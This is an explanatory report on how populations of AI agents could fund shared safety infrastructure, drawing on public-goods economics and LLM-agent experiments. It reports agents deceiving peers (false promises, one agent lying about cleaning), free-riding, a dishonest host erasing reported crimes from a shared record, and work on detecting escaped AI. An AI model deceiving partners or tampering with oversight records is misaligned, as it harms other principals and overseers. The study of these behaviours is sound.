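# How populations of AI agents could fund shared safety infrastructure without a central authority

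## Shared safety infrastructure and why agents underfund it

An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, sometimes with the principal's money. OpenAI's Operator, an early commercial agent, could compare products in a web browser and buy one. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a report by the web-security company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700 percent. They also cite an attack that OpenAI agents carried out on their own against Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

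A hijacked AI agent can pass malicious text to its trading partners, and a fraud that works on one agent will probably work on thousands built on the same model. Shared monitoring, auditing and incident reporting would protect all of them, including those whose principals had paid nothing, so each principal does best when the others pay. Economists' usual remedy for this problem is a tax, but the principals of AI agents live in many countries, and no single government can tax them all.

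### What the infrastructure would consist of

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a long catalogue of candidates. It defines agent infrastructure as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that shape how agents deal with the world. It compares changing an AI model's behaviour to training a driver, and infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. The catalogue covers tools for tracing actions to agents and users, shaping interactions, and detecting and repairing harm. Some of it, such as messaging protocols, is mainly a convenience. Shared safety infrastructure is the narrower set of monitoring, auditing, incident reporting and oversight services that protect many agents and people at once.

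*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed plan for monitoring. This Google DeepMind paper, about markets in which agents bid, negotiate and pay one another, proposes three tiers. In the first, automated overseers watch transactions in real time, enforce simple rules and flag signs of fraud or wider instability. In the second, automated adjudicators can freeze an account or a transaction while they gather evidence. In the third, human experts review only the novel or high-stakes cases. The system depends on tamper-proof ledgers and standard audit trails, which somebody has to build and maintain before any fraud is detected.

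Incident reporting provides information that no single company can collect alone. Chan and colleagues explain that the firm that deploys agent A cannot observe what happens after A passes infectious code to agent B. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by an international group of AI safety researchers, proposed shared logging to address this. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) likens the idea to aircraft flight recorders and argues that pooled records would reveal system-wide anomalies, such as a coordinated botnet, that individual agents cannot detect.

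Shared safety infrastructure also includes audits and identity checks. An auditor could certify which tools an agent can use, how much autonomy it has or how it handles private data, and agents could then refuse to deal with uncertified strangers. At a workshop that Hadfield and colleagues describe, participants designed a registry that works like a licence plate. The identifier reveals little by itself, but an injured party can ask the registry to trace it to a responsible person.

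### Who would pay

An AI agent is not a legal entity, as Chan and colleagues note, so the money it spends belongs to a person or a company. That may change in limited ways. In August 2026, Argentina's Congress was considering a form of legal personhood for agents, and Delaware had a similar proposal. But the form that Hadfield and colleagues describe is a company that humans own and agents operate, so its human owners would still bear the cost. An agent that contributes to a common fund is therefore giving or spending someone else's money. Chan and colleagues warn that it could misread its user's preferences and commit funds to a project the user does not support.

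Shared safety infrastructure currently has little funding, and some of it comes from sources with a conflict of interest. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped control, urges multi-year funding from outside the industry for the organisations that do this monitoring. Without it, the paper argues, they will keep working on short cycles and depending on the companies they monitor. Certification has had a similar problem. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking their privacy policies. One study that Chan and colleagues cite found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

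Some proposals would have agents finance the services themselves. In *The Agent Economy* (2026), agents vote in decentralised autonomous organisations (associations that run on blockchain programs), and the common treasury pays for shared infrastructure and insurance. A treasury still needs income, and *Governance by Design* (2026) argues that the technology for agents to make small payments exists, but that rules for allocating capital to governance "remain to be built".

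Contributors also face indirect burdens. A company that reports an incident risks its reputation, and *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a study of simulated agent societies, likewise found that reporting has a downside for the reporter. Competition makes these burdens harder to bear. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points out that rigorous safety checks raise an agent's computing costs and slow it down, so a careful agent may lose business to less careful rivals. A voluntary payment into a common fund creates a similar disadvantage because it raises the contributor's costs but not its rivals'.

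### What a provider could withhold from non-payers

A public good benefits everyone once it exists, including those who did not pay for it. Textbooks usually define it as a good that one user can benefit from without leaving less for others, and that the provider cannot stop anyone from using. Free-riding means enjoying such a good while leaving others to pay for it. Most of the proposed services have a public part and a part that the provider could sell.

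| Service | Benefit that reaches everyone | Part the provider could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction monitoring | Fewer frauds and worms in circulation | Screening of a member's own trades |
| Incident database | Flaws that developers repair after a report | Early warnings and search access |
| Pooled audits | Pressure on developers to fix unsafe designs | The certificate |
| Identity registry | Easier tracing of rule-breakers | Registration, and entry to markets that require it |

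The right-hand column matters because a provider can charge for anything it can withhold. But exclusion also harms members. If the database hides a warning about a new worm from non-members, their agents catch the worm and pass it on to members. An identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it, so a registry that turns away the poorest principals becomes less useful to the rest.

Safety software can have both public and private benefits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes OpenShell, an open-source program from the chipmaker NVIDIA that confines an agent to a sandbox and freezes it if the supervisor disconnects. Anyone may copy the code, so NVIDIA contributed to a public good by writing it. Each operator pays to run the program and gets much of the benefit by avoiding damage from a runaway agent. Chan and colleagues think companies have strong reasons to build oversight tools,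 because these make agents more usable, but doubt that a market will supply as much as would be best for society. For example, a developer might hesitate to let users block activities that earn it money.

### What "without a central authority" means

A central authority is a single body able to compel every agent or principal to pay. Without one, governments can still tax and regulate the principals within their borders, a marketplace can expel a seller, a contract can bind its signatories, and a program can hold deposits until stated conditions are met. But each of these mechanisms applies only to people who joined it or who live in its jurisdiction.

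Several of the proposals fit this description. Hadfield and colleagues say their identity scheme would not need new legislation or a new government body, because companies could start by adopting existing standards. Tomašev and colleagues suggest identifiers that an agent or its owner controls without a central registry. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places such arrangements between the market and the state, as shared resources looked after by the communities that depend on them.

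A body without the power to tax can still do harm if it controls the shared records. In one simulation with agents from several organisations in *Guardrails Between Agents*, a dishonest host erased crimes from the record, including some that its own organisation's agents had reported. The remedy was a shared record in which each organisation could check every entry for itself. Such a record reduces the need for a trusted operator, but someone must still pay for it.

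### The public goods game

Economists study free-riding with a simple experiment called the public goods game. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a typical version with ten agents built on language models. In each round every agent has 20 tokens and privately decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows fivefold, and all ten agents receive equal shares of it, whatever they put in. For n agents, each with e tokens and a multiplier r, the payoff is:

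payoff of agent i = e − cᵢ + (r/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here cᵢ is agent i's contribution. With r = 5 and n = 10, a token in the pool returns 5 tokens to the group but only half a token to the agent that gave it. If all ten agents give everything, each ends with 100 tokens; if nobody gives, each keeps 20. An agent that keeps its 20 tokens while the other nine give everything ends with 110, and one that gives everything while the others give nothing ends with 10.

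An agent therefore ends up with the most tokens by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. In a single round of this game, the only Nash equilibrium is for every agent to contribute nothing. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) shows that, in general, individual and group interests conflict only when the multiplier is between 1 and n. Below 1, the pool destroys value, so nobody should contribute. Above n, an agent gets back more than one token for each token it contributes, so contributing serves its own interest as well as the group's.

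The result is a prediction about agents that care only about their own payoff in the current round. If the same agents meet repeatedly, a contribution in one round may affect what others do in later rounds, and the agents in the language-model experiment were instructed to take that into account.

### How much spending is efficient

In the game, the last token does as much good as the first, so the group does best by contributing everything it has. Safety spending probably has diminishing returns. The first monitor on an unwatched market catches the crude frauds, while the tenth catches only a few that the other nine missed. At some point, spending another credit is no longer worthwhile, even for the group.

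In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson gave the rule for finding that point. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* explain it with two flatmates, Cecil and Dorothy, who are choosing how large a flat to rent. If Cecil would give up $6 for another square foot, Dorothy would give up $5, and the extra foot costs $10, neither would pay for it alone. But together they value it at $11, so they can split the cost in a way that leaves both better off. They should keep adding space until their combined willingness to pay for one more foot falls to $10. The benefits add up because both flatmates can use the same square foot, whereas they can't both eat the same piece of chocolate.

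This is the Samuelson condition: at the efficient amount, the marginal benefits summed over everyone equal the marginal cost. It takes an especially simple form if each person's benefit fᵢ depends only on the amount Y of the public good, and money left over counts one for one:

f₁′(Y) + f₂′(Y) + … + fₙ′(Y) = c

Each term on the left is how much one person values a little more of the good, and c is the cost of that extra amount.

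People who decide separately each compare the cost with only their own term on the left, as *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (2025) shows, and ignore the benefit to everyone else. In an example from the lecture notes, two people each value Y units of the good at √Y, and each unit costs 1. The efficient amount is 1 unit, but either person, paying alone and considering only their own benefit, would buy a quarter of a unit. The gap widens as the group grows, because the sum on the left gains terms while each person still counts only their own.

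### A population of 100 agents

A single numerical example lets us compare ways of raising the money. Suppose there are 100 agents, each with a different principal, and money is measured in credits. The agents could share a safety service that comes in two versions.

With the adjustable service, any amount of money buys some protection. Total spending of G credits is worth aᵢ ln G to agent i, where ln is the natural logarithm, so one more credit is worth aᵢ/G, which shrinks as spending grows. Half the agents have a = 20. The other half have more at stake, perhaps because they handle larger payments, and have a = 40. The values of a add up to 50 × 20 + 50 × 40 = 3,000, so the Samuelson condition is 3,000/G = 1, and the efficient amount is 3,000 credits.

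If each agent decides separately how much to pay, they spend 40 credits in total. An agent with a = 40 gains by adding money as long as 40/G is greater than 1, so until the total, G, reaches 40. At that total, another credit is worth only half a credit to an agent with a = 20, so those agents pay nothing. The high-stakes agents can divide the 40 credits in any way; an equal division is 0.8 credits each. One more credit would then be worth 75 credits to the population, but no agent has a reason to pay it.

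Raising total spending from 40 credits to 3,000 would create a net gain of about 9,990 credits, or roughly 100 per agent. If everyone paid an equal share of 30, every agent would be better off than when acting alone, low-stakes agents by about 56 credits each and high-stakes agents by about 143. With 1,000 agents in the same proportions, the efficient amount rises to 30,000, but uncoordinated spending stays at 40.

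Spending on shared safety depends on how many separate principals own the agents. A company that owned ten of the high-stakes agents would weigh the benefit to all ten and spend 400 credits by itself, and a company that owned all 100 agents would spend the full 3,000. A market with a few very large principals may fund more of its own protection than one with many small ones, but it would depend on those few.

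The fixed service costs 3,000 credits, and each agent values it at 70. Economists call it a threshold good because it exists only if contributions reach a set total. The Samuelson condition does not apply because the amount of the service cannot vary. Instead, the service is worth funding if its total value exceeds its cost, and here the value is 7,000 credits against a cost of 3,000. An equal share is again 30 credits, which leaves each agent 40 credits ahead.

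Here nobody paying is still an equilibrium, because a single agent would have to spend 3,000 credits to gain 70. But there are also equilibria in which the agents buy the service. If all 100 pay exactly 30 credits, each is pivotal, meaning the service is funded only if that agent pays, and an agent that withdrew would save 30 credits and lose 70. Uneven splits can also be equilibria. As few as 43 agents could cover the cost at just under 70 credits each while the other 57 pay nothing, though every agent would prefer to be one of the 57.

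The equal division is also fragile. Suppose agents lose their money if the total falls short, and an agent thinks each of the other 99 has an independent 99 percent chance of paying. The chance that all of them pay is about 37 percent. Paying 30 credits for a 37 percent chance of a service worth 70 is a bad bet, so the agent keeps its money, and others who reason the same way do too. An assurance contract, under which a pledge takes effect only if enough others pledge, removes the risk of paying and getting nothing because the total fell short.

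Agents' confidence that the others will pay would not help fund the adjustable service. If an agent with a = 40 knew that the other 99 would each pay 30 credits, it could keep its own 30 and lose only 0.4 of a credit from the slightly weaker protection.

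## Voluntary contributions: what AI agents pay when nothing binds them

The simplest way to fund shared safety infrastructure is to ask every agent to contribute and let each decide how much to give. Agents that care only about their own payoff would give little. In the example of 100 agents, they would give 40 credits instead of the efficient 3,000. In experiments, agents built on language models usually give much more than purely self-interested agents would, but many give about the same amount whether or not the project is worth paying for.

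### A shared target and a risk of losing everything

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that earlier researchers designed to study climate policy. Six agents start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every agent privately gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool, and all six then see what each has given. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, the agents keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round.

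The pool is a threshold good, like the fixed service in the example, and its value depends on p. If all six agents pay an equal share, each is certain to keep 20 units. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p and otherwise loses everything, which averages 40(1 − p). Paying is therefore worthwhile when

20 > 40(1 − p), which means p > 1/2.

Agents that pay nothing keep 36 units on average at p = 0.1, so the target isn't worth reaching. They keep only 4 at p = 0.9, so paying is much better. A single agent faces the same choice if the other five each give 20, because the pool then reaches the target only if that agent gives 20 too.

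Nobody paying is also an equilibrium whenever the risk p is below 1, because one agent with 40 units can't reach 120 alone. When p = 0, a payment leaves the agent that makes it worse off and helps nobody.

### Paying at every level of risk

Huynh and colleagues tested five commercial models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In the main runs, six copies of one model played together, with ten games at each of 11 risk levels from 0 to 1. All the models except Grok gave roughly the fair share of 20 units at every positive risk, and their average contributions were nearly the same below and above a risk of 1/2. Grok gave about 35 units at low and high risk.

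When the risk was zero, four of the five models still contributed. Grok gave an average of 37.4 units, Claude 20.9, Gemini 20.0 and Qwen 18.0, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing. Human groups playing by the same rules in earlier climate research did respond to the risk. Half met the target when the risk was p = 0.9, and none did at p = 0.1.

Caution could explain some of this flat pattern, since an agent that strongly dislikes losing everything might sensibly pay 20 units to remove even a 10 percent risk. But caution can't explain paying at p = 0 or after the outcome is certain. When a model played with five scripted partners that always gave 4 units, the pool passed the target without its help. Grok then gave another 16.2 units on average, Qwen gave another 8.1, Claude gave about one more, and Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing more. The prompt did not display the running total, so some of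 these payments may have come from adding it up incorrectly.

Most of the models understood the stakes, but they kept paying the same amount in the game whatever the risk. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy would earn more at a given risk, and they changed their answers as the risk changed.

An agent in a group that made the best choice at every risk level would have kept 25.5 units on average, but Gemini agents kept 20.0, Qwen agents 10.9 and Grok agents 5.0. Grok's groups met the target in every game, so a fundraiser who counted only successful campaigns would rate them as highly as Gemini's, but a principal who saw the account balances would rate them lower.

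### What happens when the instructions are selfish

The original prompt did not tell the agents what to aim for, but it called the pool a "climate account", described the loss as a disaster and said that the group must reach the target. Huynh and colleagues replaced these phrases with neutral ones, and most of the models still paid at zero risk. The researchers then added an opening statement that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

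Average payments per agent, out of 40 units, were as follows:

| Model | Original prompt, p = 0 | Selfish goal, p = 0 | Selfish goal, p = 0.1 | Selfish goal, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

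The ideal row would be 0 at p = 0, 0 at p = 0.1 and 20 at p = 0.9. GPT-5.6 Luna came closest. Claude and Gemini stopped paying when there was no risk, but still paid the full share to avoid a 10 percent risk. Qwen cut its payments at every risk level and never reached the target, even when missing it meant a 90 percent risk of ruin. Grok's payments hardly changed.

An agent told by its principal to save money could therefore cut only wasteful payments, or cut payments that would have protected the principal, depending on the model. Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of the goal, and only in groups of identical agents, so these figures are a poor guide to how agents would respond to any particular instruction.

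*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence that instructions matter. The researchers asked three models to write strategies for several games, including the public goods game, and then to turn each strategy into a short program. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and half for a selfish one. The researchers ran each program against every possible history of play in a four-player game. Collective strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 68 percent of the time and selfish ones 8 percent, compared with 67 and 9 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, at 39 against 14 percent, partly because its collective strategies tended to wait for all the other players to contribute.

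More capable models may not be more generous under such instructions. The February 2026 abstract of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* reported that when agents put individual gain first, newer models tended to produce worse results for society than older ones. Huynh and colleagues also cite evidence that reasoning models free-ride more.

### How agents differ from people

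People in public goods experiments typically give 40 to 60 percent of their endowment in early rounds and less afterwards, according to *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026). Many people contribute only if others do, so a few free-riders can gradually discourage the rest.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that most models did not reduce their contributions over time as people do. Groups of four agents played for ten rounds with 20 points per round, and each point in the pool returned 0.4 points to every member. The human benchmark was a contribution of 50 percent of the endowment in the first round and 15 percent in the last. Eight of eleven models started close to the human figure, but none finished close to it. Seven gave more at the end than at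 the start, including Gemma-2-9B, which went from 50 to 99 percent. Three did not change, and only Qwen3-32B declined, from 15 percent to nothing.

A simple program written to contribute when others do matched the human pattern much more closely, with contributions falling from 48 to 7 percent. Rising or constant contributions could help a voluntary fund, which would otherwise expect its income to fall. But they also mean an operator can't use decades of human experiments to predict how much money agents will give after the first appeal.

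Changes to the prompt could sharply reduce the same models' cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two agents choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other, a self-interested persona eliminated cooperation in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. An instruction to reason step by step reduced Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 percentage points. Listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points, although the order doesn't affect the payoffs. These were small open-weight models that ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the exact numbers may not carry over to the strongest commercial agents.

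Groups of agents can also resemble groups of people even when the individual agents don't behave like individual people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine open-weight models with data from a large human experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. With the model the researchers selected, cooperation fell early and then stabilised, as it had among people. But the agents varied less than the people did and reacted differently to their neighbours. Variation between agents matters as much as the average contribution for a fund that depends on a few generous contributors or is vulnerable to a few determined free-riders.

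### One missed payment

Agents from many owners will run on different models. Huynh and colleagues tested such a mix by putting two models in the same six-player game. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target in all 60 of their games. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

Groups usually failed because of a single missing contribution of 2 units. Gemini agents almost always give exactly 2 in every round. Qwen agents often give 2 for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth, which leaves the pool at 118, 2 short of the target. In mixed games where a fair share from every agent in the last round would have exactly met the target, Qwen gave nothing 92 percent of the time and Gemini 0.1 percent. Qwen agents also do this when they play only with each other, so they reached the target in just 2 percent of those games.

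Groups of Claude agents coped with the same partner because they paid slightly more than they needed to. One Grok agent overpaid by enough to save five Qwen agents from failure in most games. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna free-rode on Grok's overpayment, but Qwen did not. GPT-5.6 Luna's average payment fell to 10.5 units when it was grouped with five Grok agents.

The fixed service in the example has the same weakness if the requested contribution is exactly 30 credits per agent. At 33 credits, the service can lose nine payers and still collect 3,003. But then no agent is pivotal, because any one of them could keep its 33 credits without affecting the service. Purely self-interested agents would therefore withdraw one by one until the margin was gone. A safety margin works much better with agents that pay by default than with agents that calculate whether their payment is needed.

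### What agents say to one another before paying

Messages can raise contributions even without enforcement. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model 20 tokens each per round. Contributions to a shared pool were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so each contributed token returned only 0.32 tokens to the agent that gave it. Agents were prompted to maximise their own earnings. Depending on the condition, they could send no messages, public messages to everyone, private messages to one other agent, or both kinds.

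The table gives the share of decisions in which an agent contributed anything at all, with the average contribution out of 20 in brackets.

| Model | No messages | Public messages | Private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% (10.0) | 100% (20.0) | 100% (16.6) |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% (9.95) | 100% (12.4) | 100% (10.0) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% (9.7) | 100% (15.1) | 98% (13.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5% (5.6) | 99.5% (15.0) | 31.5% (3.3) |
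| Grok 3 | 4.5% (0.4) | 95% (19.0) | 77.5% (12.2) |
| Qwen Plus | 0% (0.0) | 55.5% (5.25) | 15.5% (1.22) |

Public messages increased the amount that every model gave. The cooperation percentages don't show all of this increase, because an agent that gives a single token counts as cooperative. Without messages, Claude cooperated in every round but gave only half its tokens, compared with all of them with public messages.

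Private messages may be worse than none, perhaps because they encourage side deals that nobody else can check, but the evidence is weak. It rests on Gemini's fall from 55.5 percent without messages to 31.5 percent with private ones. The other five models gave at least as much with private messages as with none. In another run without messages or a manager, Gemini cooperated 96 percent of the time, so two runs of the same condition differed by more than the supposed effect. Seyedin and colleagues ran only a few trials per condition and gave no estimates of variance. The gains from public messages are more convincing, since they appeared in all six models and were very large for Grok.

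A public board where agents announce their intended contributions would be easy to build, but it would also attract false promises. When messages were public, a classifier flagged a third of Qwen's promises as deceptive. How much damage one such agent does depends on the type of public good. In one unmanaged group, four Claude agents and one Qwen agent cooperated 99.5 percent of the time, and Qwen contributed close to the full amount. In mixed groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two models' contributions fell towards zero by the twentieth round. The pool in this game had no target, so a missing payment only made it smaller. In the collective-risk game, a much smaller shortfall could make everyone lose their savings.

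Messages may even increase the gains from free-riding. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had four Gemma-3-12B agents choose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning up the pollution that would eventually stop the apples from growing. Three agents had instructions to be benevolent, and one had instructions to deceive the others for its own benefit. When the agents could send public messages, the deceptive agent's average earnings rose from 3.76 to 7.13 apples per round, while each benevolent agent's fell from 2.14 to 1.38.

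The deceptive agent claimed to be cleaning in 43 percent of the rounds in which it harvested. Its partners could see a record of past actions, but they still cleaned more. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of agent did badly when agents could exchange messages, because a partner could stop cooperating with it. Agents that share a clean environment can't withdraw the benefit from one liar without losing it themselves. The same would be true of a common fraud monitor. Publishing a list of who has paid may shame some agents into contributing, but it does not stop others from using the service without paying.

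Messages can also spread good behaviour. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a team version of the prisoner's dilemma, a single agent trained to cooperate could make untrained agents more cooperative through conversation alone. A voluntary fund might therefore benefit from a few persuasive contributors, but persuasive free-riders could reduce contributions.

### When principals copy the agents that earn most

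Even if every agent on the market starts out generous, principals will compare results, and some will switch to whichever agent leaves them with more money. Over time, this can make the population less generous even if no individual agent changes its behaviour.

Huynh and colleagues used payoffs from their games to simulate agents that tended to switch to the model of an agent with a higher payoff, and calculated which models would dominate in the long run. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to its partners. At p = 0.9, the resulting groups reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent if models were chosen at random.

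Selection can favour a model that harms itself because agents in the same group share the same outcome. Suppose five agents each pay 20 units and a sixth pays 18, so the pool misses its target by 2. At p = 0.9, the five keep an average of 2.0 units each and the sixth keeps 2.2. Had the sixth paid 2 more, it would have kept 20 units for certain. But it did better than its partners, so anyone who looks only at that group will copy it.

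In a population of 30, with agents meeting in random groups of six, Gemini won at moderate and high risk. An agent that often ruined its group now had to compete with agents from groups that had succeeded. The winner changed once the population reached seven or eight agents, although at low risk Qwen still won in both cases. The results held for larger populations and stronger selection, but not for weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the models.

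A safety service for an entire market resembles the single group of six, however large the market is. In the example, two agents with the same stakes get the same protection from the adjustable service. If one pays 30 credits and the other pays nothing, the second ends up 30 credits richer than the first, whatever the other 98 do. A principal who compares them will choose the one that does not pay. The principal cannot look to a successful group elsewhere in the market for comparison, because everyone shares the same service.

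Competition between separate groups can reverse this pressure. Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*. According to Huynh and colleagues' summary, prompts collapsed into defection when they evolved under selection between individuals but stayed prosocial under selection between groups. Rival marketplaces could provide such competition if each funded its own monitoring and traders preferred the safer ones. A service that protects agents in every marketplace would not create this competition, because traders would have the same protection wherever they traded.

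Large groups also make generosity harder to sustain. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and either a selfish or a collective attitude. Users tended to copy others who earned more. In the public goods game with groups of four, the population ended with 65 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, and 40 percent of users chose the collective attitude. With groups of 64, these figures fell to 4 percent and 11 percent.

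Part of the reason is that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of collective users by chance. If half the users are collective, this happens in about one group of four in 16, and such a group's success can attract imitators. It almost never happens in a group of 64. Contributors also get back less of what they give in larger groups. The pool doubled in value whatever the group's size, so a contributor got back half of its own contribution in a group of four, but only about 3 percent in a group of 64. The simulation therefore doesn't isolate the effect of group size from that of the smaller return. Real safety services probably have both problems, since a larger market brings more strangers and leaves each contributor with a smaller share of the benefit.

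Willis and colleagues treat the result as a warning about where imitation leads, not as a forecast. Their simulated users have no brand loyalty and pay nothing to switch. Still, agents that do well in small experiments may do badly in large markets. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found more generally that interaction can magnify, create or reverse the biases of individual models, and that these effects do not change in proportion to group size, so we can't predict what 100 agents will do from six that fund a target.

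Some populations stay cooperative under selection. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that a bias towards cooperation persisted in populations of 12 agents. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 agents built on GPT-4o played a repeated prisoner's dilemma while their prompts evolved over 100 generations. Cooperation survived, but its stability depended heavily on which agents were connected to each other.

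The choice of model can also reverse the result. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the better-earning half of the agents survived each generation and gave advice to their replacements. Cooperation in a donation game rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. The design could not rule out that the models tended to rewrite strategies in a particular direction, regardless of which strategies had earned more.

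These cooperative results are weaker evidence for voluntary funding than they look. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can stop helping a partner who exploits it, and in the donation game it can refuse to help agents with a bad reputation. A contributor to a market-wide monitor cannot withhold the benefit from free-riders in this way unless somebody adds a way to punish or exclude them.

### Default generosity among the 100 agents

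Suppose the 100 agents in the example behave as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did under the original prompt. The operator of the adjustable service announces a target of 3,000 credits, and every agent pays 30. Without any contract or sanction, the population gets the full gain of about 9,990 credits over what separate decisions would have produced.

Then the 50 principals with low stakes tell their agents to cut costs, and those agents stop paying. Spending falls to 1,500 credits. Each of the 50 saves 30 credits and loses about 14 credits' worth of protection, for a net gain of about 16. Each high-stakes agent loses about 28 credits' worth of protection and still pays its 30. If half of the high-stakes agents then stop paying too, those that stop gain about 2 credits each, and spending falls to 750.

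Even with only 25 agents still paying, the population would keep about 81 percent of the possible gain, because the first few hundred credits buy the most valuable protection. Voluntary giving could therefore be a reasonable way to start an adjustable service, if some principals will tolerate paying for the others. It would be far riskier for the fixed service, which would end if one agent withdrew. Without refunds, the other 99 agents would then lose 2,970 credits.

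Generous agents also let whoever writes the appeal set the size of the budget. If the operator announced a target of 6,000 credits and every agent paid 60, the extra 3,000 credits would buy protection worth only about 2,080, leaving the population 920 credits worse off than with the smaller target. A dishonest operator could ask for 30 credits each towards a monitor that detects nothing, and agents that pay equal shares without checking the benefit would fund it too. This would be the market's equivalent of paying at zero risk. Principals who discovered this would have good reason to block their agents from making any contributions, including useful ones.

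## Peer punishment and reward

Agents that contribute voluntarily have no defence against one that stops paying. One remedy that needs no central authority is to publish what each agent paid and let agents spend their own money to reward or punish each other. Economists call this costly sanctioning. Sanctions usually raise contributions among people, sometimes almost to the maximum. They have often failed to do so among language models, some of which mainly punished the agents that gave most.

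### One round of fines

Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used rules that make the arithmetic easy to follow. Seven agents play the public goods game with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Each agent then gets another 20 tokens for sanctions and keeps whatever it does not spend. A reward costs the giver 1 token and gives the recipient 1. A fine costs the giver 1 token and takes 3 from the recipient. The sanctioning stage therefore adds this to an agent's payoff:

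20 − (rewards and fines given) + (rewards received) − 3 × (fines received)

Suppose six agents contribute all 20 tokens and the seventh contributes nothing. The table shows how many tokens each agent has at the end of the round.

| What happens | Each contributor | The free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| All seven contribute, no fines | 52 | 52 |
| One free-rides, no fines | 47.4 | 67.4 |
| One free-rides, six contributors spend 1 token each on fines | 46.4 | 49.4 |
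| One free-rides, only five contributors pay for fines | 46.4, or 47.4 for the one that held back | 52.4 |

Six fines make free-riding a mistake, because the agent would have had 52 tokens if it had contributed. Five fines are not quite enough.

Fines are expensive for the group. The free-rider costs the group 12 tokens, and the six fines destroy another 24, which the group recovers only if the free-rider then contributes for at least two rounds. If everyone believes the threat of fines, nobody has to carry it out and the group loses no tokens.

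Rewards, unlike punishments, are needed even when everyone contributes. In every round, the other agents would have to give each contributor about 15.4 tokens more than they give a free-rider to make contributing worthwhile. Rewards transfer tokens without destroying any, but each agent would do better by accepting rewards and giving none.

### The second-order problem

If the free-rider contributes 20 tokens in the next round, each of the other six gains 4.6 tokens, whether or not it helped to pay for the fines. Each would therefore prefer the others to do the punishing. Enforcement is itself a public good, and *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains that cooperators who do not punish end up better off than those who do. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

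In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) explain why, in theory, the option to punish should make no difference if all players are purely selfish. A fine in the last round can't bring any future benefit, so nobody pays for one. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody contributes in that round either. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

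### What people do

Fehr and Gächter tested the prediction on 112 students, who played in groups of four for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and each token in the pool returned 0.4 tokens to everyone in the group. When the same four people stayed together, they contributed an average of 18.2 tokens in the final round with punishment and 3.2 without. When the researchers reshuffled the groups every round, the figures were 12.3 and 1.9.

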